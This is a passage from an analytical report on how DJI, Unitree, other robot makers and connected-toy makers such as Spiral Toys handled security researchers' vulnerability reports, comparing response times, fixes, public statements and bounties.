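On 23 July 2020 the French security firm Synacktiv published an analysis of DJI GO 4, the Android app that controlled many of DJI's drones. The American firm GRIMM also examined it. DroneLife (2020) reported that both firms found the app could update itself without going through Google's app store. DJI could therefore change the software on a customer's phone without Google checking it. The app also contained code from the Chinese social network Weibo that could collect private information and install other apps.

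DJI replied that the researchers had found "typical software concerns" and two "hypothetical vulnerabilities", with no evidence that anyone had exploited them. It defended the forced updates on safety grounds. Some pilots use modified apps to get round altitude limits and no-fly zones, and DJI wanted to replace those apps with the official one. This is a serious argument, because a drone near an airport can endanger aircraft, but it does not explain why the updates had to bypass Google's store.

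On 31 July, eight days after the analysis appeared, DJI removed the Weibo code from the app and began sending updates through Google's store. Synacktiv then published similar findings about DJI Pilot, an app for commercial customers. In its 5 August reply, DJI (2020) called the first report "exaggerated and misleading" but also said it had promptly fixed what the report described. It disputed the second report in more detail, saying that DJI Pilot had never contained the Weibo code and that only the version on DJI's own website updated itself outside Google's store.

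Customers learned much less from the release notes for the new versions of DJI's apps, which mentioned only crashes and stability, according to DroneXL's *DJI updates DJI Go and DJI Go 4 app* (2020). CISA now tells companies to avoid this kind of silent fix.

DJI had some reason to be suspicious of Synacktiv, which had worked for DJI's competitors, as DroneXL's *DJI Pilot app shares same security flaws as DJI Go 4* (2020) noted. But two firms had found the same update mechanism, and DJI removed features, which strongly suggests that those features had existed.

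The repair doesn't seem to have lasted. Fourteen months later, River Loop Security's *Security Questions Regarding the Recent DJI Go 4 App* (2021) described an update mechanism that still bypassed some of the Google store's controls. The versions from DJI's own update service also requested more permissions than the store's version, and several different packages had the same version number, so owners could not use it to tell which software they had. DJI GO 4 disappeared from Google's store in 2021 without an official explanation. Since then DJI's website has been its main source, and users have to allow installations from outside the store, which Android blocks by default for security reasons.

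### DroneID, 2022 to 2023

DJI's drones broadcast a signal called DroneID, which gives the position of the drone and its pilot so that police or airports can find them. DJI had said the signal was encrypted, but this was wrong and the company withdrew the claim. Bender (2022), in *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted*, then described how to read the signal with inexpensive radio equipment. The error mattered most in war zones, where anyone who picked up the signal could locate the pilot.

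The most thorough study of DJI's drones came from researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. In *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023) confirmed that anyone could read the DroneID signal. They also studied the firmware directly and sent several models large numbers of partly random commands to see which commands caused faults. They found 16 vulnerabilities of varying severity. Some let a person with access to the drone take full control of its software, change its serial number or remove its no-fly limits. An attacker could trigger 14 of the 16 through the pilot's smartphone and make a drone crash in flight.

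The researchers had reported these flaws through DJI's bounty in 2022, and DJI fixed all 16 before they presented the work in San Diego in early 2023. Ruhr University Bochum at first announced only that DJI had taken steps towards fixing them, but corrected this a day later, on 3 March, in *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI* (2023). Neither side has published the dates of the report or the fixes, so it is unknown how long DJI took.

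DJI thanked the researchers in its public response, quoted in DroneXL's *DJI addresses concerns about drone pilots’ location available to public* (2023), but did not change DroneID. It argued that US and European regulators were making similar broadcasts mandatory, and promised only to "explore possible solutions". The regulatory argument was a reasonable defence of the broadcast, but it did not excuse DJI for having told pilots that the signal was encrypted.

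### The Romo, 2026

Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday rental company, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The servers accepted his vacuum's credential and gave him data from thousands of other machines. SharkNinja's cloud had the same kind of fault.

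The Verge, an American technology site, broke the story on 14 February (Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* carries the same text). In a demonstration on 10 February, Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries within nine minutes. With DJI's portable power stations, which use the same servers, the total exceeded 10,000. The Verge's reporter gave him the serial number of a colleague's Romo, and Azdoufal correctly saw that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery left. He also produced an accurate floor plan of the home.

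The evidence of camera access is narrower. Azdoufal showed live video only from his own vacuum, bypassing its PIN, and said he had also tested remote viewing and control with a friend. Gonzague Dambricourt, a French technology executive, told The Verge that he had used a limited version of the tool to watch his own Romo's camera. By the day of the demonstration, DJI had blocked access to other people's cameras, microphones and controls. DroneXL (2026) wrote of Azdoufal driving strangers' vacuums and watching their living rooms, which goes beyond what The Verge saw. However, DJI conceded that the flaw could have exposed live video.

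DJI and The Verge give different accounts of the repair. DJI says it found the problem in an internal review in late January, issued a first cloud fix on 8 February and completed the repair with a second on 10 February. But at 12:28 p.m. Eastern time on 10 February, a DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the problem the previous week. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed the reporter thousands of vacuums still sending their data. His access ended by the next morning. DJI then admitted that the first update had not reached every server.

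Azdoufal doubts DJI's claim that it found the flaw itself, and only DJI's internal records could settle the question. Even if the claim is true, the company knew for about two weeks that outsiders might be able to reach cameras in people's homes. DJI does not mention having switched off remote viewing during that time.

In its second statement to The Verge, DJI called the risk to live video "theoretical" and said that nearly all the activity it had identified came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". It has not explained who was behind those exceptions. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, which followed in March, did not mention them and said the company had found no evidence of misuse. DJI had also stressed to The Verge that the vacuums' connections were always encrypted. That is true, but it did not prevent Azdoufal's access,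 because encryption protects data on its way to the server and he was reading it from the server as an accepted customer.

Two other flaws were still open when The Verge published. One let a person watch a Romo's video without its PIN, which Azdoufal had done with his own machine. The Verge considered the other too serious to describe. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reports that DJI later promised to fix this second flaw within weeks. DJI's assurance in its March statement that its updates "fully resolve the issue" covers only the server flaw.

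Azdoufal had not followed the bounty's rules. He posted about his discoveries on social media as he made them, and he told The Verge that following the rules would probably have left the flaw open for longer. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* reports that he shared an email in which DJI still promised him $30,000 for one of his discoveries. DJI confirmed that it had paid a researcher, but did not name him or say which flaw the money was for.

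The company also announced more outside audits and closer work with researchers. One result appears to be DJI's *External Product Security Officer Program*, which invites selected researchers to test particular products with help from DJI's security team. DJI also plans a Local Data Mode, which would let a Romo work without sending video or maps to the company, but *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* still listed it as "coming soon" in September 2026. DJI had announced work on an offline mode for its drones in August 2017, after the Army's ban, and its app for commercial pilots had one by 2020, but it later sold the Romo, a vacuum with a camera and a microphone, without a similar mode.

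### 2017 and 2026 compared

| Measure | Finisterre, 2017 | Romo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Two weeks of silence on his question about servers; one day for the full report | Date of first report unknown; Azdoufal says DJI never answered his emails |
| Time to fix | Within a day, by DJI's account | About two weeks after DJI says it found the flaw |
| Left open | Nothing known | Two further flaws when the story appeared |
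| Public statements | Called him a hacker and denied threatening him | Announced the fix too early, then corrected itself within four days |
| Treatment of the reporter | Restrictive contract, legal letter, no payment | $30,000 and no known legal letter |

The treatment of researchers improved most. Azdoufal gave DJI more reason to complain than Finisterre had, at least about procedure, yet DJI spoke of him politely in public and paid him the sum that Finisterre had given up. The company had already become more courteous by 2023, when it thanked the German researchers. It was also under outside pressure, because in December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission had added DJI to a list of companies it considers a security risk, which blocks new DJI products from the American market. Another quarrel with a researcher would have hurt the company, so the payment is weaker evidence of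 a change in attitude than it first appears.

DJI's statements about its security have improved less. In 2017 it admitted to the letter, then three days later denied having made a threat. In 2020 it acted on findings and then called them misleading. In 2026 it announced a repair that it had not finished, but unlike in the earlier cases, it explained the mistake within days and gave dates for both updates. SharkNinja gave customers neither a cause nor a timetable for its repair.

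DJI still struggles to answer researchers' messages. In 2017 it admitted it might have missed emails and promised to improve. In 2026 Azdoufal said he had received only automated-sounding private messages on X. DJI says two researchers reported the Romo flaw through its bug bounty program, so the program may work better than ordinary email. However, an owner who finds a flaw by chance may not know the program exists.

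DJI's repair times show no steady trend. It closed server flaws in a day in 2017 and within about two weeks in 2026, but needed six months to fix the wider account problem in 2018. Neither private reporting nor publicity fully explains the difference. Finisterre and Check Point both reported privately, but Finisterre got a quick repair and Check Point waited the longest. The DJI GO 4 changes and the final Romo update both came soon after outsiders demonstrated the problems to the press.

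DJI also repeated its underlying mistake, which was having too little in place to limit the damage once somebody had a working credential. In 2017 keys left in public code opened customers' files, and in 2026 one customer's valid credential opened other customers' vacuums. By DJI's count, more than 300 researchers have sent reports to its bounty program, yet the company launched its first product for use inside the home with this weakness. DJI says that the Romo holds three security certifications. If any of the assessors examined the servers before February, they missed a basic fault.

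### Parrot, Autel and Skydio

Much less is public about DJI's competitors. Parrot, a French rival, comes up mainly because its public relations agency sent the second Synacktiv report to DroneXL. In July 2020 DJI called itself the only major drone manufacturer with a bug bounty, and by August it had dropped the word "major". DJI made these claims about its rivals during a dispute, and they are now six years old.

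Little is on record about how Autel, another Chinese maker, and Skydio, an American one, have answered researchers. That doesn't show that they handle reports better than DJI, because they may have received few or none. Schiller and colleagues chose to study DJI because it held an estimated 94% of the consumer market in 2021, and they noted that few academic studies had examined the security of any civil drones.

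## How have makers of robot dogs and humanoids answered researchers?

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who both tried to get DJI's attention about its security flaws in 2017, later began studying robots made by Unitree. The company, based in Hangzhou, China, sells robot dogs and humanoids cheap enough for hobbyists to buy and take apart. In 2025 Unitree gave the two men vague answers, then stopped replying. Six weeks after they went public, it replied to another researcher overnight, and in 2026 it paid him. Researchers have still kept finding the same kinds of flaws in its robots.

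Most of the public record on legged robot security concerns Unitree. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security firm Alias Robotics, says researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to obtain. Its rivals' robots may have just as many flaws that outsiders haven't had the chance to find.

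### The Go1's remote-access service, spring 2025

Unitree's Go1 robot dog, launched in 2021, connected to an outside remote-control service whenever it started up. Anyone with the right key could use that connection to reach the dog and, through it, the owner's network. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), notes that the dog's documentation did not mention the service and that owners had no chance to refuse it.

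According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, someone who found the service's web interface could see where Go1s were and watch live video from any that were online, without logging in. If the owner had kept the factory password, the intruder could also control the dog. Makris and Finisterre tested this on each other's dogs. They also found that dogs at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point.

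AHA!'s timeline starts with a message to Unitree on Twitter in December 2023 about a suspected but unconfirmed backdoor. The researchers published their findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed Unitree the next day, giving it no time to fix the problem first. Unitree cancelled the backdoor's access key on 23 March by AHA!'s dates, or 24 March by its own, and shut the service down on 29 March, a week after the email. Unitree made these changes in the cloud, so owners had nothing to install, but AHA! still advised them to disable the backdoor program because a new key would restore access.

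TechBullion published Unitree's full statement in *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. The company agreed that intruders could have controlled customers' dogs and watched their video. It said that hackers had obtained the key illegally, that an outside cloud provider had issued and stored it, and that its loss was "unrelated to security management of Unitree". But Unitree had chosen that provider and installed its program on the dogs. The company also said that Go1s were offline unless customers connected them, and that very few were online.

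Unitree also denied that the service was a backdoor, saying it had not hidden the program and any owner could log in with the default password and see the files. That is a fair point about concealment, but the same password let intruders take control. Makris told Axios that he could not say whether Unitree had meant to create a backdoor or had been careless. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House committee on China, called the breach "intentional", a stronger claim than the researchers' evidence supports.

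Unitree assured customers in the statement that its newer robots, the Go2, B2, H1 and G1, had never used the service and were not affected. On 14 April Makris discovered a different, worse flaw that turned out to affect all four.

### UniPwn, 2025

Owners send these robots Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. Every unit encrypted that exchange with the same keys and barely checked who was sending. A person nearby could hide commands in the settings, and the robot would run them, giving that person full control of the machine. An infected robot could then find and infect others within Bluetooth range. Makris and Finisterre named the flaw UniPwn and called it the first public exploit against humanoid robots, although researchers had reported weaknesses in SoftBank's and UBTECH's humanoids in 2017.

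Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis*, describe how they tried to report the command injection flaw to Unitree. Finisterre first contacted the company on 14 May 2025. Unitree had no mailbox for security reports, so he emailed a long list of sales, marketing, personnel and engineering addresses, and also tried LinkedIn and GitHub. He gave the email the subject line "First, and last attempt" because Unitree had ignored earlier reports. Researchers at Darknavy, a Chinese security firm, had contacted the company in 2022 and received no answer either.

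This time Unitree answered at once and suggested a future bounty. At the end of May it created a security mailbox. The researchers offered to demonstrate the flaw in person, or to work on a borrowed robot like those Unitree lends to influencers, but Unitree refused both. By late June it was replying less often, with only an apology and a request for more time. On 20 July it wrote that repairs would need a "full system iteration taking quarters or years" and mentioned a planned security portal. It sent nothing more after 25 July.

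This account comes from the researchers, who caused some of the difficulty themselves. While trying to agree on how to report the flaw, they also pressed Unitree about its use of licensed code from MIT. In July, Makris posted the robots' shared encryption keys on X. The researchers' timeline lists negotiations over the terms of disclosure but no date when they gave Unitree the full technical details. Unitree may therefore not have known exactly what to repair until they published, though the posted keys should have been reason enough to start work.

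They published on 20 September, 129 days after the first contact. By then the police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he had tried to warn the force beforehand and that it had ignored him.

Unitree responded publicly on 29 September. It said that "some users" had discovered vulnerabilities, that it had "immediately" begun work on them, and that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. "Immediately" is hard to accept, since Finisterre had first written to the company 138 days earlier. The claim about the fixes is also hard to reconcile with the July message, which suggested the work would take quarters or years. Either Unitree had done most of it in ten weeks, or it had repaired less than it implied.

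On 7 October, AHA! checked recent updates and found that they did not fix the flaw, according to its *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). This does not prove Unitree's statement false, because the company had only promised fixes in the near future. Evidence about what happened next conflicts. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), which relies on a report by the news site Tech Times, says that independent researchers had still not documented a public patch and that robots on sale still had the weak authentication. But an attack on the G1 published in August 2026 needed a key specific to each robot, which suggests that Unitree had by then stopped relying on one shared key, at least on that model. Unitree has not published an advisory that names the repaired versions.

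UniPwn led Makris to decide that he would no longer warn Unitree before publishing. In February 2026 he disclosed a flaw in the way Unitree encrypts its firmware updates that could let someone alter an update and have a robot accept it. Unitree had opened a reporting programme three months earlier, but AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) says that nobody had tried to notify the company, "given past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications". NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a record in the US government's vulnerability database, says that the flaw appeared to affect everything Unitree then sold, but that there was no publicly documented way to plant a malicious update without the owner's knowledge.

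### Data sent to servers in China

Mayoral-Vilches had separately found that Unitree robots streamed data to servers in China without telling their operators. IEEE Spectrum wrote that this could "potentially" include sound, images and spatial data. Humanoid Guide later wrote, without that qualification, that he alleged the G1 regularly sent audio, video and location.

In the same statement of 29 September, which Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports, Unitree replied that its robots work offline unless a customer connects them. It said a connected robot may send basic information, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. Unitree also said it collected no private or sensitive data without the user's authorisation, and promised to improve how it manages permissions to reduce "misunderstandings".

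The two sides agree that a connected robot sends something to Unitree, but disagree about where it goes and what it contains. The point about working offline does not help customers who connect their robots, as some functions require. In May 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) described tests by Benn Jordan, who makes videos about technology. Jordan also saw traffic to Chinese servers, and thought the robot sent it when its software detected that nobody was watching. Such deliberate concealment would be far more serious than an undisclosed status report, but the claim rests on one tester's reading of the traffic. Humanoid Guide knew of no independent audit of the whole system that had settled the dispute.

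### Two flaws in the Go2, October 2025 to February 2026

Security researcher Olivier Laflamme split the cost of a Go2 with a colleague, Ruikai, and spent a week looking for weaknesses in it. On 29 October 2025, 39 days after UniPwn was published, he wrote to Unitree's security mailbox to ask how to report one. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) gives a dated account of what followed.

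Unitree replied the next day. It received the technical details and a video, and asked the two researchers to repeat the test on newer firmware. Their attack failed on that firmware because the ordinary Go2 no longer exposed the communication channel they had used. The same day, they found another way to reach the faulty code, through data stored in the robot's phone app. Unitree's staff had reproduced both problems by 18 November.

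Laflamme's confidential report leaked on 6 November, when a researcher at a Chinese security lab shared the link on X. Laflamme had given the hidden web address only to Unitree, so it must have left the company somehow, but he does not mention any explanation from Unitree. He believes the researcher made an honest mistake and did not know the report was private. The post came down on 7 November, and Laflamme and Unitree moved their conversation from email to Telegram.

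Unitree launched its reporting programme, the Security Response Center, on 19 November, 60 days after UniPwn was published. It had mentioned the portal in July.

The repairs took longer. On 30 December Unitree told Laflamme that it had released one fix and was working on another, but his timeline lists both under the same CVE number, so it is unclear which was finished. On 24 February 2026, 118 days after his first message, Unitree released firmware V1.1.13, which fixed the flaw that allowed the attack through the phone app. It also tightened its review of the scripts that users upload to its online marketplace. Laflamme published his findings that week. He relied on Unitree's security team for his statement that the patches had gone out.

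The other flaw, which lets someone run programs on the robot without a password, will probably stay open in the education model, the EDU. Laflamme attributes this to the product's requirements, presumably because buyers want to program the robot through that channel, but Unitree could still require a password for it. The decision could affect many of Unitree's customers. Humanoid Guide reports that universities, research institutions and individual developers accounted for 74% of the company's humanoid sales in 2025, though the figure does not cover robot dogs.

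Laflamme still praised Unitree. He wrote that its staff had always replied promptly and treated the two researchers with respect, and that the company was clearly trying to rebuild trust after UniPwn. He also thought its security team was "stretched extremely thin". His post and AHA!'s notice about the firmware flaw, in which AHA! complained of hostility, came out within a day of each other.

### UniBLEed, 2026

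Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 humanoid and found a way to take over the education version from within Bluetooth range. He called the attack UniBLEed. Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Unitree's cloud would release a robot's secret key to anyone with a free customer account, without checking that the customer owned the robot. The mistake resembled those in DJI's and SharkNinja's servers. A stranger with the key could exploit mistakes in the robot's Bluetooth and Wi-Fi software to control the computer that moves the G1.

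An intruder could have spied through the G1 or switched off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). A hacked G1 could also attack other G1s nearby, though Laflamme tried this with only two robots in one room. He found a second flaw, in the service behind the robot's AI chatbot, that gave similar control to someone on the same network.

The researcher found the cloud mistake in May 2026. Unitree added the ownership check between 1 July and 6 August, about two months after his report and within the usual 90-day disclosure period. He published on 27 August. By then, new attackers could no longer get the key for a stranger's robot, but anyone who already had one could still use it, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The faults inside the robot needed a firmware fix, and no fixed version had been confirmed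 when he published. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cyber-security agency, lists firmware up to 1.5.2 as vulnerable.

Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, five days after publication. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the update should block the attack but that Laflamme has not tested it. Owners had to learn the version number from him and from journalists. The Hacker News had asked Unitree which releases were safe and had received no answer when it published its article.

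Unitree paid Laflamme a $5,000 bounty on 6 August, with $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the chatbot flaw, according to the timeline in his post, which Paganini quotes. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I. put his total at $6,700, most likely because Unitree paid him another $1,700 after August.

### Has Unitree changed?

The table compares the four disclosures.

| | Go1 | UniPwn | Go2 | UniBLEed |
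|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | 22 March 2025, a day after publication | From 14 May 2025 | 29 October 2025 | About two months before the cloud fix |
| First reply | Unknown | Prompt, but silence after 25 July | Next day | Unknown |
| Time to fix | 1 or 2 days for the key | No fix found after 146 days | 118 days for the phone-app flaw | About two months in the cloud, longer for firmware |
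| Left open | The program on dogs whose owners did not remove it | Unclear | The flaw that needs no password, in the education model | Robots still on old firmware |
| Public statement | A vulnerability, not a backdoor | Most fixes complete | None known | None known |
| Treatment of the reporter | No known contact before the key changed | Offers refused, emails unanswered | Praise from the researcher, but a leaked report | Thousands of dollars |

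Unitree may have reformed. It now answers researchers, reproduces the flaws they report and pays them, and it made its cloud repair before UniBLEed appeared. Part of the change began before UniPwn became public. Unitree created its security mailbox in May 2025, advertised for security staff around June and was planning the portal by July. Laflamme's praise does not appear to have been given in return for payment, since he gave it in February 2026 and the first bounty in his account of the G1 work dates from August.

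A less flattering explanation is that Unitree began treating bounty hunters well once bad publicity could cost it money. In early September 2025 it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $7 billion, and news of a worm that spreads between humanoids could put off investors. In June and July 2026, according to Humanoid Guide, the Pentagon linked Unitree to Chinese military technology and the US Federal Communications Commission put it on the same kind of security list as DJI. These pressures gave Unitree reasons to be polite to researchers, regardless of what its engineers thought.

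Motive is hard to establish from outside, so the robots' flaws are better evidence, and they favour the second reading. UniPwn worked because the software did not check the Wi-Fi settings it received over Bluetooth. Eleven months after UniPwn was published, UniBLEed exploited another part of the G1's Wi-Fi setup that accepted an owner's settings without proper checks. CISA recommends searching for similar mistakes after finding one, and a thorough search should have found this one. Unitree also had reason to check its cloud service. *Skynet Starter Kit*, presented by Qu, Xu and Xiao at a hacker conference in Germany in December 2025, described a flaw in Unitree's cloud management that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Five months later, Laflamme found the missing ownership check. The two flaws may be different, but the first was a good reason to examine the whole service.

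Qu works at Darknavy, the firm that Unitree ignored in 2022. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes Qu taking control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

Jordan's tests support the same conclusion, since he could still run commands on a Unitree dog through the Wi-Fi password field in 2026. However, Posch does not give the firmware version, and the dog may have missed an update. Another flaw of the same broad type, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10, appeared for the Go2 on 24 October 2026. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4 as affected and gives no fixed version, though a machine-written suggestion on the same page recommends 1.1.11.5. If Unitree numbers its releases in order, owners who installed V1.1.13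 in February were already past the affected versions, but they cannot be sure without an advisory from Unitree.

Both readings can be partly true, because a few conscientious people can run a reporting programme well while other teams keep shipping unchecked code. Laflamme's remark about an overstretched security team fits this explanation. Unitree now treats people who write to its mailbox much better, but there is little sign yet that it finds such mistakes before strangers do, or that it tells owners plainly which robots are safe.

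### Ghost Robotics' Vision 60

Like Unitree, the American company Ghost Robotics has had security flaws in its products. Its Vision 60 is a rugged robot dog made for armed forces and security teams rather than consumers, and these buyers might expect a higher standard. The Spanish researchers Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio discovered three high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app, which INCIBE has published.

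Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises the flaws. Someone connected to the robot's own Wi-Fi could open its control pages without a login, watch its cameras, steer it and trigger the emergency stop. A person with a modified app could join a session unnoticed beside the real operator. An attacker on the local network could cut the operator off and prevent them from regaining control. These attacks require access to the robot's network, so the danger is narrower than that of a cloud flaw that reaches customers everywhere, but a soldier or guard may be using the robot close to people who want to interfere with it.

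According to INCIBE's notice, "no solution has been reported at this time". That could mean that Ghost Robotics never answered, is still working on a fix, or has told its customers privately, as a military supplier might. The dates of the researchers' first message and any reply are not public, so the company's response time cannot be compared with Unitree's. Less is publicly known about a fix for the Vision 60 than for Unitree's G1, which starts at about $13,500.

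### Boston Dynamics and other makers

Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the robot dog Spot, has a reporting policy but no well-documented dispute with researchers. On its *Vulnerability Reporting* page, the company welcomes reports and promises to investigate and respond to them "in a timely manner", but sets no deadline. It pays no bounties. Anyone who submits a report agrees not to tell a third party about the flaw until Boston Dynamics can confirm a complete fix.

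SharkNinja's policy contains almost the same open-ended condition. Boston Dynamics also reserves the right to use a report in any way it sees fit, and its page offers no safe harbour. These terms don't show that the company treats researchers badly. It may fix flaws quickly and quietly, which would leave little public evidence.

AgiBot, a humanoid maker in Shanghai, published fuller terms on 4 September 2026. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), the company aims to acknowledge a report within five business days, assess it within ten and provide a fix or a stopgap within 90 days where feasible. It promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith, accepts anonymous reports and says it will publish an advisory with each fix. The policy excludes products past their support date and flaws that AgiBot's own staff have already found,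 so a researcher who reports one may get nothing. The policy is too new for anyone to know whether AgiBot follows it.

ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of robot dogs for industrial sites, has a *Responsible Disclosure* policy that invites reports through a dedicated security address. The invitation refers to the company's online services and to robots the company owns and operates. Customers who find a flaw in a robot they have bought would have to ask whether the policy covers it.

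## How have makers of connected toys answered researchers?

Connected toys are dolls, stuffed animals and small robots that send what a child says or does to a phone app or to the maker's servers. The danger is in what they collect, since many record children's voices and some of the newest keep whole conversations. Most can't physically hurt anyone, unlike a humanoid or a drone. Their makers have responded to researchers in very different ways. Spiral Toys ignored warnings about its CloudPets toys in the winter of 2016–17 and then denied having received them. Bondu, which makes an AI plush toy, fixed a similar flaw about two hours after the first email in January 2026.

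### CloudPets' unanswered warnings

CloudPets were stuffed animals that let children exchange recorded messages with parents and relatives through a phone app. Spiral Toys, a small California company, owned the brand. By 25 December 2016, anyone on the internet could open its customer database without a password, and Shodan, a search engine for connected machines, had listed it. Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their data has leaked, reconstructed what happened next in *Data from connected CloudPets teddy bears leaked and ransomed*.

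The database held 821,296 accounts and references to 2,182,337 voice recordings. The recordings were stored separately on Amazon's cloud, but anyone with a recording's web address could play it. Spiral Toys had scrambled customers' passwords with a strong method, but it accepted passwords of a single letter, which undid much of the benefit. Its tutorial video showed a customer choosing a password of three neighbouring keys. Hunt quickly cracked many of the passwords. He told CNN (2017) that many parents had probably not realised that a connected teddy bear puts their children's voices on an Amazon server.

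Two people who had independently found the database tried to warn the company. One wrote on 30 December. The other wrote on 31 December to the support address on the CloudPets website, but the message bounced. He then tried the contact in the company's domain registration, which led to a marketing firm, and on 4 January he wrote to the business that hosted the server. Neither got an answer.

On 7 January someone deleted the databases and left a ransom demand in their place. Two more demands had appeared by the next day. Criminals were doing the same to many other unprotected databases that month.

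By 13 January, Shodan no longer found an open CloudPets database. The exposure had ended within 14 days of the first warning, faster than LG and SharkNinja made their repairs. But this comparison makes Spiral Toys' response look better than it was, because extortionists had removed the original data on the eighth day and the company had still not answered anyone or told its customers.

Researchers at the security firm Context had been trying even longer, since October 2016, to tell Spiral Toys that the toy used none of Bluetooth's built-in security, so a stranger nearby could connect to it and turn it into a listening device. They sent several emails and messages on Facebook and Twitter but got no reply.

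### What Spiral Toys told the public

One of the people who had found the database gave Hunt data from it. Hunt then asked Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai, a reporter at the technology site Motherboard, to contact the company, because journalists often get replies that researchers don't. Franceschi-Bicchierai called several numbers, but they were dead or nobody answered. Hunt published in late February 2017, about two months after the first warning.

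Spiral Toys replied within hours. Its chief executive, Mark Myers, told the trade publication Network World that nobody had stolen voice recordings and that reports of a leak were "completely false", according to Consumerist's *CloudPets “Smart” Toys Leak More Than 2M Voice Recordings, Other Personal Data* (2017). Myers could at most have said that the company knew of no theft. In his defence, the open database contained only references to the recordings, and Hunt agrees that nobody knows how many recordings outsiders downloaded. But Hunt had listened to several with their owners' permission, getting past the same weak protection that a thief would have met.

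Within a day, Hunt rebutted the claim that the company had never received any warnings by pointing to an entry dated 31 December in its support-ticket system. Myers then acknowledged that a reporter had tried to reach the company several times, but said "you don't respond to some random person about a data breach". Most people who report flaws are strangers to the company, so a maker that follows this rule will learn about its flaws later than others do.

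Spiral Toys gave conflicting dates in its notice to California's attorney general. It wrote that it first heard of a possible breach on 22 February, but also that it had fixed the problem on 9 January. If the second date is right, the company knew about the open database 44 days earlier than it reported. California law already required companies to tell residents when someone had taken their login details.

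Spiral Toys also said it had cancelled all existing passwords, but Hunt could still log in with his old one. The service now rejected new passwords as short as his, though it accepted "cloudpets". The company planned to email about 500,000 users, but Hunt had received 583,503 addresses, which covered only about 71% of the accounts.

Hunt thought the company's finances explained some of the silence. Its stock market value had fallen by more than 99% to about $262,000, and the CloudPets Twitter account had posted nothing since the previous July. He had concluded that the business had closed. Myers answered the press within hours, so it was still operating, but it may well have had nobody whose job was to read security reports.

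In 2018 Mozilla hired the security firm Cure53 to audit the CloudPets toys. *CloudPets' IoT Toys Earn Scathing Security Audit* (Walsh, 2018) reported that the known flaws remained 16 months after the leak became public, and that the company had refused to address them. Walsh writes that Spiral Toys "did nothing", which is a little unfair, because it had at least tightened its password rules. But anyone could still use the toys to communicate with children, some 20 months after Context first wrote about the Bluetooth weakness.

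In late 2015, a breach at VTech, which sells children's tablets, had exposed children's names, birth dates and photographs together with their parents' home addresses. Hunt and Franceschi-Bicchierai had worked together on that case too, and Hunt wrote that it should have been the wake-up call. Soon after the breach, Hello Barbie, a talking doll, drew criticism for sending children's conversations to the internet.

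### Cayla and the German ban

Germany banned another talking doll, My Friend Cayla, without waiting for its maker, the American company Genesis Toys, to fix it. The doll held conversations with children. In December 2016, the Norwegian Consumer Council reported that Cayla and another toy, i-Que, failed basic standards of security, privacy and consumer rights, according to *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla* (2017) by BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations.

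On 17 February 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), Germany's regulator for telecommunications and other networks, announced that it had banned the Cayla doll and had already taken some off the market. German rules forbid objects that hide a camera or microphone and can transmit unnoticed, and the regulator treated Cayla as one of these. Reuters' *Germany bans talking doll Cayla, citing security risk* (2017) also mentions the risk that outsiders could hack the doll's software, but the ban would have applied to a doll with the same hidden microphone even if no one could hack it.

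The ban came less than 90 days after the Norwegian report, so the regulator moved faster than many makers do. The ban stopped shops from selling the doll (Conradis, 2017, *Regulator tells parents to destroy 'spy' doll*), but it could not change the dolls families already owned, and the regulator asked parents to destroy those. BEUC objected that this left families with no toy and little prospect of compensation. Parents who missed the news kept an insecure doll, a problem that a cloud fix would have avoided.

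### Two makers that repaired their toys

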